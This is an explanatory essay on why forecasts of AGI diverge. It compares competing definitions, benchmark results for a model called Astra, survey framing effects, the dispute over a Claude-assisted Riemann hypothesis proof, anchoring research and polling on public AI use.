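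Hanna and Bender worry most about how the term "AGI" affects public policy. They cite Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who said that we shouldn't worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI will solve climate change. Such a promise excuses today's emissions by appealing to a machine that nobody has specified. They suggest asking anyone who promotes or fears AGI which social problems they cover up by talking about it. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* similarly argues that people who warn of extinction help sustain the image of all-powerful AI that its sellers promote.

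This is a good criticism of how people use the term, but it doesn't show that there is nothing to forecast. Railway promoters in the 1840s made wild promises to investors, but Britain still got its railways. Hanna and Bender also describe ChatGPT as proficient at one thing, predicting words. These models began with word prediction, but the description is a poor guide to what Astra can do.

The vagueness also has an explanation that doesn't depend on commercial motives. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) applies an idea from the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who noticed that some terms in politics, art and morality both describe a thing and pass judgment on it. Competent speakers can argue about such terms forever, whatever the evidence. "Intelligence" seems to be one of them. When researchers claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model, their critics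 largely agreed with them about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as a sign of AGI. On this account, better models won't end the argument, and general agreement that AGI has arrived may take a very long time.

### Where does the Bay Area begin?

In June 2026, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving answered the charge of vagueness by comparing the approach to AGI to a drive from Los Angeles to the San Francisco Bay Area. At the start nobody doubts the direction, and disputes about where the Bay Area begins grow only as the car gets near. The passengers can sensibly ask how long the drive will take even though the boundary is vague, because from Los Angeles it makes little difference whether they measure to the southern edge of the area or the middle.

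Ord makes the same point in his essay for Forethought, using the analogy of hikers who see a mountain rising through the clouds. They won't be able to say which step takes them into the cloud, but they are still wise to rope themselves together before visibility drops. He thinks the concept of AGI was most useful from a distance and that by March 2026 things were "already getting a bit misty".

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, described AGI in almost the same way in 2026 but concluded that people should stop using the term. She calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When every AI system did a single job, such as filtering spam, the term was useful for referring to something much more capable. Now the best systems meet some people's definitions but fall well short of others'.

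Whether Ord or Toner is right depends largely on how much time separates the points at which AI meets different definitions of AGI. Toner points out that if AI improved evenly, like a child growing up, it would meet all the definitions at about the same time. Uneven progress can put many years between them. The comparison to driving from Los Angeles to the Bay Area makes this look like a small problem, because the Bay Area is small relative to the length of the drive. With AGI, the gap could be very long: Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought AI had met their standard by 2023, while the median LEAP expert expects AI to meet the panel's standard in 2050, if it does so this century. A forecast that doesn't specify a standard could therefore be off by 27 years even if the forecaster is right about the technology.

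Irving's comparison also doesn't weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They could agree that AI is heading toward AGI, as the car is heading for the Bay Area, and still say that nothing special happens when AI crosses the threshold.

### Is the argument itself a sign that AGI is near?

According to an argument that circulated online in 2025, AGI must be very close because people disagree about whether AI has already reached it. The analogy is to friends planning a holiday in New York. They easily agree to buy plane tickets, and don't discover until the trip is close that one of them meant Brooklyn and another meant a particular show on Broadway.

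Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives a way to test this:

odds after seeing the dispute = odds before × (chance of a dispute if AGI is near ÷ chance of a dispute if AGI is far)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI is near, and that a dispute is 90% likely if it is. If they think a dispute would be only 10% likely with AGI far away, seeing one should raise their estimate that AGI is near to 90%. But if they think a dispute would be 60% likely even with AGI far away, seeing one should raise their estimate only to 60%.

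The weaker result is more realistic, because people have many reasons to argue about AGI however far away it is. Some have money at stake. Others disagree about how technology changes societies in general, and *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) attributes much of the debate over whether AGI will be transformative to that disagreement. A mistaken belief that AGI is near would also start the argument, since people examine a definition more closely when they expect to need it soon. Such a mistake is possible because, unlike the friends going to New York, nobody knows the arrival date.

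Dropping physical work from the definition also brings AGI closer without any progress in AI. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, predicted that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics". The LEAP panel's definition of AGI covers the reading and the office politics but not physical work such as greasing a car.

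At most, the dispute shows that AI has met the easiest definitions of AGI in use. Huang's choice of a viral-app standard doesn't change when AI will meet the LEAP panel's more demanding one.

The dispute over whether AGI has arrived is some evidence of progress, because hardly anyone was arguing about that in 1995. But the main change since then is in what AI can do, which people can examine directly. The dispute adds very little for someone who already knows Astra's test results and how badly AI agents have run real businesses.

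### What to ask instead

Toner recommends that anyone who expects AI to change the world should say which milestone would do so and why. For example, fully automated AI research might start an intelligence explosion, and AI as adaptable as people might cause permanent mass unemployment. These milestones could arrive years apart, which a single date for AGI would hide. Similarly, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), want the research field to set more specific and more varied goals and to include more people in choosing them.

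In Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra proposes a more vivid milestone: a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems with enough chips, power stations, factories and robots to keep running and multiplying if every human suddenly died. In early 2026 she thought this might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. She expects that many people who say AGI is already here would find her forecast absolutely crazy. She counts that in the milestone's favour, because it exposes a disagreement that the word "AGI" had obscured. Even this milestone would be hard to date exactly, because she expects a period when robots do most of the work and nobody is sure whether the few humans still involved are essential.

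Specific questions can reveal agreement too. Three of the Asterisk essay's writers, drawn from both sides, spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and found none. All the essay's writers thought AI might outscore human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but none would be very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029.

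The other half of the proposal is to plan for several dates. Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 by American presidential terms, which gives a 28% chance that transformative AI arrives in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later still. A government that planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of planning for the wrong one. Ord wants governments to prepare for early arrival somewhat more than its probability would justify, because that is when they will be least ready. He also told Wiblin that they should start work on institutions and treaties that may take many years. Kokotajlo, Narayanan and their co-authors agree on several measures that make sense on any timeline, including independent audits of AI companies, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise inside government.

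Precise questions have drawbacks, as Ord explained when a reader of the Forethought essay objected to his loose definition. He could have forecast when AI will be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs, which is easier to check. But the answer would depend heavily on the last 1%, such as jobs that people reserve for a human because somebody has to be legally responsible. He would still have to work out how that date relates to what he cares about, such as the deadline for making AI safe.

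Some decisions also depend on one broad threshold. A student considering ten years of medical training wants to know whether the work will still need people when she finishes, and she can't learn that from a list of forty separate capabilities unless someone combines them into an overall judgment. Contracts need a trigger as well. According to the commentator natlikethat's newsletter, *Why there is no AGI*, the old agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI allowed OpenAI's board to declare that it had achieved AGI and withdraw Microsoft's rights to its technology. In April 2026 the companies replaced that clause with a fixed date in 2032, which is easy to agree on but doesn't depend on what AI can do by then.

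## How the definition changes the verdict

Microsoft and OpenAI could replace AGI with a date in 2032 because they only needed to know when their deal would end. A forecaster still needs a definition of AGI, because any year she gives is the year AI will meet some standard. The standards people use measure quite different things, from paid work to speed of learning.

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, J. E. Aguilera Briones used several definitions of AGI to test the claim that the AI of 2024 and 2025 already qualified because it beat a well-educated adult at many mental tasks. The claim held under a definition based on task performance and failed under three others. It couldn't be settled under an economic definition, because nobody had shown how much labor the systems could replace. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring alone, so the exact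 tally is weak evidence. But the definitions in everyday use also disagree with one another, and simple arithmetic can explain why.

### "Most economically valuable work"

OpenAI's Charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard takes this to mean that a system must be capable across many kinds of work and must do the work without a person directing every step. Neither condition has a numerical threshold. "Most" could mean more than half of all wages, hours, tasks or occupations, and "humans" could mean the average worker in a job or the best one. The wording also leaves open whether manual work counts.

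An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that remote work earns 40% of all wages, and that an AI system can do 85% of it, measured by wages, better than the people who do it now. The system can't do any manual work. Its share of all paid work is:

0.40 × 0.85 = 0.34

Three people can agree about what the system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because they count different things. Someone who counts all wages will say that the system does about a third of economically valuable work, well short of "most". Someone who counts only remote work will get 85% and may announce that AGI has arrived. Someone who counts only occupations the system can take over completely could get zero, since every occupation may include at least one task it can't do, such as calming an angry client.

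The two counts won't necessarily give the same verdict as the system improves. If it learned to do all remote work perfectly, it would still cover only 40% of wages. Even if it could replace every office worker in the world, it would not be AGI on the all-wages count until it could also do physical work.

The total can also shift. Suppose that competition from the system halves what employers pay for the work it can do. Out of every $100 in wages, pay for that work falls from $34 to $17, and the total falls to $83. The system's share of economically valuable work drops from 34% to about 20%, although it can do exactly the same tasks as before. To be checkable, the Charter's definition would have to specify which year's wages to use.

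The leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI set the threshold for AGI at $100 billion in profit. But profit is a poor measure of intelligence. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, point out that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions. And if several companies sold equally good general systems, competition might leave none of them with much profit.

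### Better than which people?

Google DeepMind's 2023 paper *Levels of AGI* replaces the single threshold with two scales, breadth and skill. A chess program can be far more skilled than any person and still be narrow. The paper measures skill by rank among people. A general system is "Emerging" if it does about as well as an unskilled person or slightly better, "Competent" if it at least matches the median skilled adult, and "Expert" if it reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults. There are two levels above Expert.

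According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, the scheme rated the leading language models as Emerging. No public system had reached Competent, the level closest to what most people had meant by AGI. A journalist could therefore write that DeepMind's researchers think AGI exists, because the models count as "Emerging AGI", or that they think it doesn't, because no public system had reached Competent.

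The LEAP panel's standard is roughly one level higher, at Expert, because the Forecasting Research Institute compares AI with the 90th-percentile professional. The standard also allows some failures and extra cost.

The panel's performance standard lets a system fail at a tenth of the useful tasks in each job, which is more generous than it looks. In the invented example, suppose the system improves from 85% to 90% of the tasks in every remote occupation, and beats the 90th-percentile professional at all of those tasks. It would then meet the standard, but its share of all wages would have risen only from 34% to 36%, and it still couldn't take over any occupation completely. The remaining tenth might also matter most, such as deciding which case to bring or which product to drop.

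The cost limit is generous too. If a translator costs $300 a day, a system that costs $1,500 a day still qualifies. AGI in the panel's sense could therefore exist for a while without most employers having a financial reason to use it, although the price of running a given level of AI has usually fallen quickly. Ranking workers by skill is the harder practical problem. Nobody rates school counsellors the way chess players are rated, so the panelists would have to vote largely on their impressions.

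### Ten abilities and one score

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define AGI without reference to work, as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. They measure this by adapting tests that psychologists use on people. They start from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into broad abilities and then into narrower ones. They chose ten of the broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% means AGI.

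| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

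Many of the tests are easy for people, such as recalling a grocery list from an earlier conversation or summarising the ending of a novel draft that the user shared the day before. Both models scored zero for storing such memories. They also lost marks on retrieval because they invented facts. A model asked how Napoleon won his South African campaign, for example, should reply that he never fought one.

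The score is more concrete than the Charter's phrase, but it depends on which abilities are included and how they are weighted. All ten have equal weight, so speed, which includes reaction time and moving a mouse pointer, counts as much as mathematics. A third of GPT-5's gain came from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that one version of the underlying theory has 16 broad abilities, and that the ten leave out six of them, including smell, touch and physical coordination. Hendrycks and colleagues say they wanted to measure the mind rather than its sensors or muscles, and that the score doesn't directly predict how much work AI will automate.

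"Well-educated" is also a stricter condition than it sounds, because a score of 100% requires mastery of everything on the list, which many people with degrees don't have. The definition lists tasks with examples but sets no fixed exam, so two graders can give the same model different scores.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't seem to have published a score for any model after GPT-5. In August 2026 their website still quoted the results for GPT-4 and GPT-5. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expected GPT-5.4, running as an agent with tools, to do better than GPT-5, especially on memory. That is a reasonable guess, since an agent can write notes and read them later. But Hendrycks and colleagues would probably object to giving full credit for such gains. They use the term "capability contortions" for cases where a model uses a strength to cover a weakness, for example by rereading a huge amount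 of text because it can't remember any of it.

Adam Khoja, one of the paper's authors, gives a 50% chance that a model will score at least 95% on this definition by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030, according to ZDNet Korea's *범용 인공지능, 2028년에 온다*. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* explains that this sort of date comes from judging how large an advance each missing ability needs. ZDNet Korea reports the conclusion that ordinary engineering could supply nearly all of these abilities. Only continual learning needed a breakthrough, about as big as the one that produced the first reasoning models in 2024.

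The score rose 30 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. At that rate it would reach 95% in about September 2028, which is consistent with Khoja's date. But two data points are very little to extrapolate from, and the memory score did not change between the two models.

His date is also more than 20 years earlier than the LEAP experts' conditional median of 2050. Both forecasts could be right, because a model could pass every test, including recalling the grocery list and holding a tune, and still be worse at tax law than a good tax lawyer.

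### What an average can hide

Adding up the marks lets a strength in one ability make up for the complete absence of another, so GPT-5's total of 57% may not mean that it was a little over halfway to AGI. A system that scores 100 on one ability and 0 on a second has an ordinary average (the arithmetic mean) of 50, the same as a system that scores 50 on both.

The geometric mean treats the two systems differently. To calculate it for ten abilities, multiply the scores together and take the tenth root:

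G = (a₁ × a₂ × … × a₁₀)^(1/10)

If ten ability scores are multiplied together, a single zero makes the product zero, however good the other nine are. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) argues that a measure of general intelligence should work more like this, because abilities depend on one another. Good reasoning, for example, is of limited use to someone who can't remember what she worked out yesterday.

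Fourati recalculated both models' scores with a family of averages that range from lenient to strict. He used a total of 58 for GPT-5, one point more than in the table above.

| Way of averaging | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (strengths make up for weaknesses) | 27 | 58 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 16 |
| Harmonic mean (stricter still) | 0 | 0 |
| Fourati's measure, which averages over the whole range | 7 | 24 |

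GPT-5's geometric mean should be zero, because it scores zero for storing long-term memories. Fourati gets 16 because he replaces each zero with a tiny positive number. Using a millionth of full marks reproduces his result, but using 1%, which is still a very low score, would give about 39. The zero is therefore more informative than either the 16, which mostly reflects the choice of replacement, or his overall figure of 24, which is partly affected by it.

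Fourati also imagines a later model that is identical to GPT-5 except that it scores 30% on storing memories. The arithmetic mean would rise only from 58 to 61, but the geometric mean would rise from 16 to about 55. People who follow different averages would therefore disagree sharply about how much progress the new model represents.

The geometric mean can also mislead. A deaf mathematician would score zero for auditory processing and therefore zero overall, which is absurd as a measure of her general intelligence. A zero should count heavily only when other abilities depend on the missing one, which is much more true of memory than of musical judgment. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero for storing memories would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total. This is good advice, because a model could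 reach Khoja's 95% threshold with nine perfect scores and only 50% for memory.

### Learning instead of knowing

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it has had. He thinks that counting what a system can do is the wrong approach. If a person and a machine each learned an unfamiliar game in 200 moves, but only the machine had practised on 10,000 similar games beforehand, Chollet would give the machine less credit.

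A bright ten-year-old does well on Chollet's definition but couldn't hold down a job. A system that had memorised the solution to every common office task might meet the Charter's definition but do badly on Chollet's.

ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions an agent needs in each new environment, so it measures part of what Chollet means. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says the test's makers had expected AI to need far more exploration than people, even when it succeeded. Programs that try everything still do, but the leading models generally either fail to understand an environment or, once they understand it, act about as efficiently as people. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra took 51.7% fewer actions per level than human players, on average.

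Counting actions still leaves out everything a model learned in training. It also can't settle whether a model is AGI, because Chollet's definition can rank two learners but sets no threshold for AGI.

Demis Hassabis describes AGI as having the full range of human mental abilities, with reasonably even performance across them, according to Bauschard's *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (2026). He has also suggested training a system only on what people knew in 1910 to see whether it could come up with general relativity. Passing would be impressive evidence, but nearly every physicist alive in 1910 would have failed. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, also sees invention as the main remaining gap, and the next version of the ARC-AGI test will focus on it.

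### Astra against each definition

OpenAI published many results for Astra, and outsiders added more. The table sets the most relevant ones against the definitions above.

| Definition | Closest published results for Astra | Does Astra meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter: most economically valuable work | 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer); 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam (office tasks); 41.4% on AutomationBench (multi-step workflows) | Share of paid work not measured |
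| Microsoft and OpenAI: $100 billion in profit | None | Not measured |
| DeepMind's levels: rank among skilled adults | None across a wide range of tasks | Not measured |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: ten mental abilities | 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, for mathematics only | Total not measured |
| Chollet: efficiency at learning new skills | 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the software around the model | Partly measured, but no pass mark |
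| LEAP panel: 90th-percentile professional in every non-physical occupation | None across occupations | Not measured |

Astra clearly improved on earlier models. Business Standard reports that it took about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, while its predecessor took 75 minutes and scored lower. Yet no row ends in a yes or no. The tests were not designed to answer these questions, and the AGI Society says no generally accepted test for AGI exists.

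The definitions also give very different weight to Astra's best results. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics on the ten-ability score, so solving mathematical research problems adds nothing to Astra's total. If Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 earned full marks for on-the-spot reasoning, the score would rise from GPT-5's 57 to 60. On Chollet's definition, the ARC-AGI-3 result alone is a very large step.

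With so much unmeasured, people have reached their own verdicts. Bauschard calls Astra "Proto-AGI". Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* compares two organisations that looked at much the same evidence. Forrester classed Astra as an early form of "competent AGI" because it can learn, collaborate and build tools, while the AGI Society concluded that the published evidence doesn't establish AGI.

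Forrester's label is easy to misread because DeepMind's scheme has a level with the same name. DeepMind's Competent level means matching the median skilled adult. Forrester's allows for close supervision, and its analysts acknowledge that Astra retains what it learns only for a session and collaborates unreliably. Astra could therefore have reached "competent AGI" on Forrester's scale but not on DeepMind's.

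### Every task or every occupation

The largest known effect of a definition is a 69-year difference between two forecasts in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* by 2047, and the same chance that they would be able to do every *occupation* by 2116. Sarma and colleagues count this difference among the effects of definition.

The invented example, in which a system can do most of the work in every occupation and all of the work in none, doesn't explain the gap between the two dates. The survey's definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) covers *every* task, including the hardest ones in each job. An occupation is mostly a collection of tasks, so if machines can do every task, it is hard to see why automating every occupation would take another 69 years. If anything, the occupation date should be earlier, because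 some tasks belong to no occupation.

Legal barriers and customers who prefer a human can't explain the gap either, since both questions ask only what machines could do.

The answers most likely differ because the two questions brought different things to mind. "Every task" may suggest a long list of ordinary activities, most of which AI seems likely to manage fairly soon. "Every occupation" makes people look for an exception, perhaps a surgeon or a novelist, and their date then depends on when they expect AI to be able to do that one job. Someone might also reasonably feel that a job involves more than its tasks, such as taking responsibility for the work and noticing what needs doing, although noticing what needs doing is also a task.

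The surveyors put the two questions to different people, so no individual researcher necessarily contradicted herself. But the inconsistency between the groups suggests that many respondents did not have a settled view. Sarma and colleagues also report that the occupation date had been 2164 a year earlier, so it moved by 48 years while the task date moved by 13. A useful follow-up would be to ask the same researchers both questions, point out any conflict and see which answer they change.

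Even with one definition, the form of the question matters. A survey can name a probability and ask for the year, or name a year and ask for the probability. A consistent person would give the same forecast either way. In practice, to use invented figures, a researcher might say that HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2045, but answer 35% when asked how likely it is by 2045. Sarma and colleagues put such framing effects at 10 to 15 years. That is much smaller than the 69-year gap between definitions, but about as large as the change in the task date between 2022 and 2023.

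HLMI is also an odd stand-in for AGI because its definition refers to "machines", in the plural. Thousands of separate programs and robots, each good at one thing, could meet it without any of them being general. So although HLMI is a very demanding standard for what machines can do collectively, it is a weak test of the generality that AGI is named for.

Surveys have not always defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) the same way. In Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012 and 2013, HLMI meant a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. GovAI's 2018 survey of the public also compared machines with the median person. The AI Impacts definition is much harder to meet than either.

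Experts expected HLMI between 2040 and 2050 in Müller and Bostrom's survey, and in 2042 in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024. The later group was dating a far more capable machine, so the similar dates don't mean that a decade of progress left experts' views unchanged. In both the 2016 and 2024 rounds of the AI Impacts survey, experts dated machines that could do every task, and the expected date moved 19 years closer between the two.

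## Judging AI by one's own work and one's own tests

Most people with an opinion about AGI have never read a survey's definition of it. They judge AI by a personal yardstick, a test drawn from their own work, skills or experience of using it. Some of the best-known people in the field do the same.

Elon Musk announced superintelligence on 22 November 2026 in a reply on X to the commentator Liv Boeree, who had joked about the Riemann hypothesis. A mathematician at Anthropic had just proved the hypothesis, until then the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics, with the help of Claude, and Musk had already called the proof a feat of superintelligence. According to El Cronista (2026), Musk didn't say which model he meant and gave no further evidence. LeCun's answer about self-driving cars and teenagers came a few hours later. He added that no robot comes close to what an untrained eight-year-old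 can do.

### How solid the proof is

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, specifies where a particular function equals zero, and those zeros describe how the prime numbers are spread out. On 20 November Levent Alpöge released his proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The proof is too long for any person to read in full, but by the next day the volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical library had certified it as correct (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

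They first had to rule out a simple trick or mistake, in which the code proves something that only resembles the Riemann hypothesis. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the library's statement of the problem, which experts had already vetted. Dozens of people then compiled the code and got the same result. Finally, several proof checkers written in different programming languages went through the logic. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that using several checkers helps because a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others.

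Alpöge also says he has proved a more general version of the hypothesis, which the certificate doesn't cover. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute hasn't decided whether to award him its $1 million prize, because it wrote the rules before AI could do such work. It is also hard to say how much of the credit belongs to Claude. Alpöge says that he steered the project towards a promising approach and that Claude then made technical advances beyond his own command of the mathematics. So the proof is very strong evidence of what an unreleased model can do with an expert, but somewhat weaker evidence of what it can do alone.

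### Each man's test favours his own view

AI helped to prove the theorem, and no car can drive itself everywhere. Neither man disputed either fact, but they disagreed about which one matters, and each chose the one that supports what he already believed.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has given the fullest argument for Musk's choice. Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* reports that Wang wrote that he had spent much of his life in mathematics and science and saw the proof as the start of a major change. He argued that if AI can do the hardest thinking people have ever done, it is intelligent enough for almost every other field and lacks only specialised knowledge and context there. He was praising a competitor's model, so he wasn't simply promoting his own.

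This argument rests on a weak assumption, that whatever is hardest for people is hardest for machines. A calculator can easily multiply two twenty-digit numbers, which most people find hard. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Supplying the missing context that Wang mentions in passing could also take years, since it is a large part of most jobs.

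People who replied to LeCun, quoted by NDTV, pointed out that a 17-year-old has had 17 years to learn about the world before the first driving lesson, and that driverless cars already carry paying customers. LeCun's comparison also holds the car to a higher standard than the teenager, because he asks it to drive in all conditions, which few teenagers could do safely after 20 hours. In addition, many definitions of AGI do not include driving.

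Still, both tests came from earlier discussions of AI. LeCun had used the teenage driver in a 2022 paper on world models, and the example follows from his technical case against language models. Nick Bostrom used the Riemann hypothesis in a thought experiment in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI, said people had named it in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. But with many well-known tests available, a person can still pick the one whose result suits them.

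### How a starting value pulls an estimate

Writers often blame disagreements like this on anchoring, the pull of a starting value on a later estimate. In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment with a wheel numbered from 0 to 100. They spun it in front of the participants, asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than the number it stopped on, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped on 10 and 45% when it stopped on 65. The participants could see that the number was random, and paying them for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

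Someone who judges AI by an old chatbot supplies her own starting value, and she knows AI has improved since. Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich studied such self-supplied anchors. In experiments published from 2001 onwards, they asked Americans questions such as when George Washington became president (1789). Many people think of 1776, the year of the Declaration of Independence, realise that it is too early and move forward from there. Epley and Gilovich found that people tend to stop at the first answer that seems plausible, which leaves them too close to where they started. Warnings and prizes for accuracy helped people to move further from their own anchors, but not from anchors the experimenters had supplied.

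Anchoring is one of the more reliable findings in psychology. The Many Labs project, which Richard Klein and colleagues published in 2014, repeated four anchoring questions in 36 samples with more than 6,000 people and found large effects for all four. But the researchers used true statements as anchors, such as telling some people that San Francisco is more than 1,500 miles from New York and others that the distance is less than 6,000 miles. A sensible person might treat either statement as a hint, so these results don't show that an uninformative number has as large an effect. The evidence is weaker for prices. When Zacharias Maniadis and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on how much money people wanted for listening to an unpleasant noise, they found a much smaller effect than the original study had.

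No published experiment seems to have randomly given people different starting values and then compared their dates for AGI. The claim that anchoring explains those dates is therefore an inference from studies of other questions. The nearest evidence is the framing effect that Sarma and colleagues report. A survey question that names a year instead of a probability supplies a possible anchor, but the two questions also differ in other ways.

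If the inference is right, the error could be large. Suppose someone last used AI two years ago and assumes it is three or four times as capable now. On METR's measure, the length of task AI can manage grows about 11-fold in two years if it doubles every seven months, and 64-fold if it doubles every four months. Either way, this person has raised their estimate by far too little.

### Telling anchoring from other causes

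People can misjudge AI for reasons unrelated to anchoring. For example, a solicitor who tried a free chatbot in 2024 and saw it invent a court case might now think AGI is fifty years away.

If the 2024 chatbot is the only AI she has used, she may be reasoning well from unrepresentative evidence. She may also be choosing a standard to fit her conclusion, counting legal research as the real test because AI failed it and she dislikes the idea of AGI. Anchoring is the narrower case in which she has seen what newer systems can do, but her first impression still keeps her estimate low.

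An experiment could separate anchoring from unrepresentative experience. Researchers would randomly assign half of a group of people who had never used AI to start with an old model and half to start with a current one, then have everyone use the current model for a month. If the two groups' forecasts ended up the same, the early difference came from what each group had seen. If the people who started with the old model still gave later dates for AGI, anchoring would be the better explanation, because the old model's mistakes are no longer much of a guide to AI.

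Researchers could check whether people choose a standard to fit a conclusion by asking them how much a test matters, then telling half of them that AI passed it and the other half that AI failed. People are choosing the standard to fit their conclusion if they expect AGI late and dismiss the test only after hearing that AI passed, or if they expect AGI soon and dismiss it only after hearing that AI failed.

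LeCun has worked on AI for decades, so anchoring and lack of experience are unlikely to explain his view. His choice of test could come from motivated reasoning or from a consistent theory, and his use of the same example in 2022 is evidence for the second explanation.

### Which AI people have used

For the general public, limited experience is a more promising explanation. In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy described a growing gap between two groups in a widely shared post, covered in The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*. One group, he wrote, had tried the free version of ChatGPT, or its voice mode, and judged AI by its silly mistakes. The other group uses the newest models professionally for programming, mathematics and research, inside agent tools such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which let a model work on a project for an hour or more.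 Karpathy thought the groups were talking past each other, since both were describing real behaviour.

He also argued that a better subscription would close only part of the gap. Models have improved most at programming and other work that a computer can check, and no such check exists for a wedding speech. AI companies also earn more from business customers and focus on their needs. A person who pays for the best model and uses it for everyday advice may therefore see much less progress than a programmer does.

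People naturally assume that the AI they can talk to is the smartest one, but Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, points to a case where it wasn't. When asked how recent its knowledge was, ChatGPT's voice mode gave a date of April 2024. He concluded that it was running on a much older and weaker model than the one used for typed chats, so people who judged AI by voice mode in April 2026 were in effect judging the AI of two years earlier.

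That gap has since narrowed. OpenAI has released a new voice model, GPT-Live, and claims that nearly all ChatGPT voice users are now on it, as McNeal (2026) reports in *OpenAI is sunsetting ChatGPT Advanced and Standard voice next month*. OpenAI planned to retire the older voice modes on 11 December, but to keep one temporarily for live video and screen sharing.

Polls suggest that few people have seen what impresses Karpathy's second group. Ipsos (2026) surveyed 2,021 American adults in early March for the research group Epoch AI.

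| Who | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | Used ChatGPT in the past week | 31% |
| All adults | Used Claude in the past week | 3% |
| All adults | Used no AI service in the past week | 49% |
| Past-week users | Did only one or two quick tasks on their busiest day | 62% |
| Past-week users | Had ever used AI for technical work | 37% |
| Past-week users | Had ever had a voice conversation with AI | 15% |
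| Past-week users | Had ever used an agent that completes tasks by itself | 9% |

Since only about half of adults had used AI that week, 9% of users is 4–5% of adults. The true share is probably a little higher, because the question left out anyone who had tried an agent but hadn't used AI that week.

Few people pay for AI either. A working paper based on card payments, described in Market Business News' *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*, found that 2.9% of American consumers in its sample paid at least one of four leading AI companies in April 2026, mostly for entry-level plans. The figure excludes people whose employers pay, who may see more of what AI can do. Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) found that 76% of employed users with an employer's subscription used AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks, compared with 38% of employed people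 on free versions. Epoch AI can't tell whether better tools lead people to use AI at work or people who need AI at work get better tools.

These figures go out of date quickly. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled in six months* reports that the share of adults using AI on at least six days a week rose from 8% in March to 19% in August. The figures also depend on the question. In February, Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 24% of adults used chatbots daily, three times the 8% Ipsos found in March. Pew asked people how often they use chatbots, while Ipsos asked on how many days they had used AI in the past week. People may well report more use when describing a habit than when counting days.

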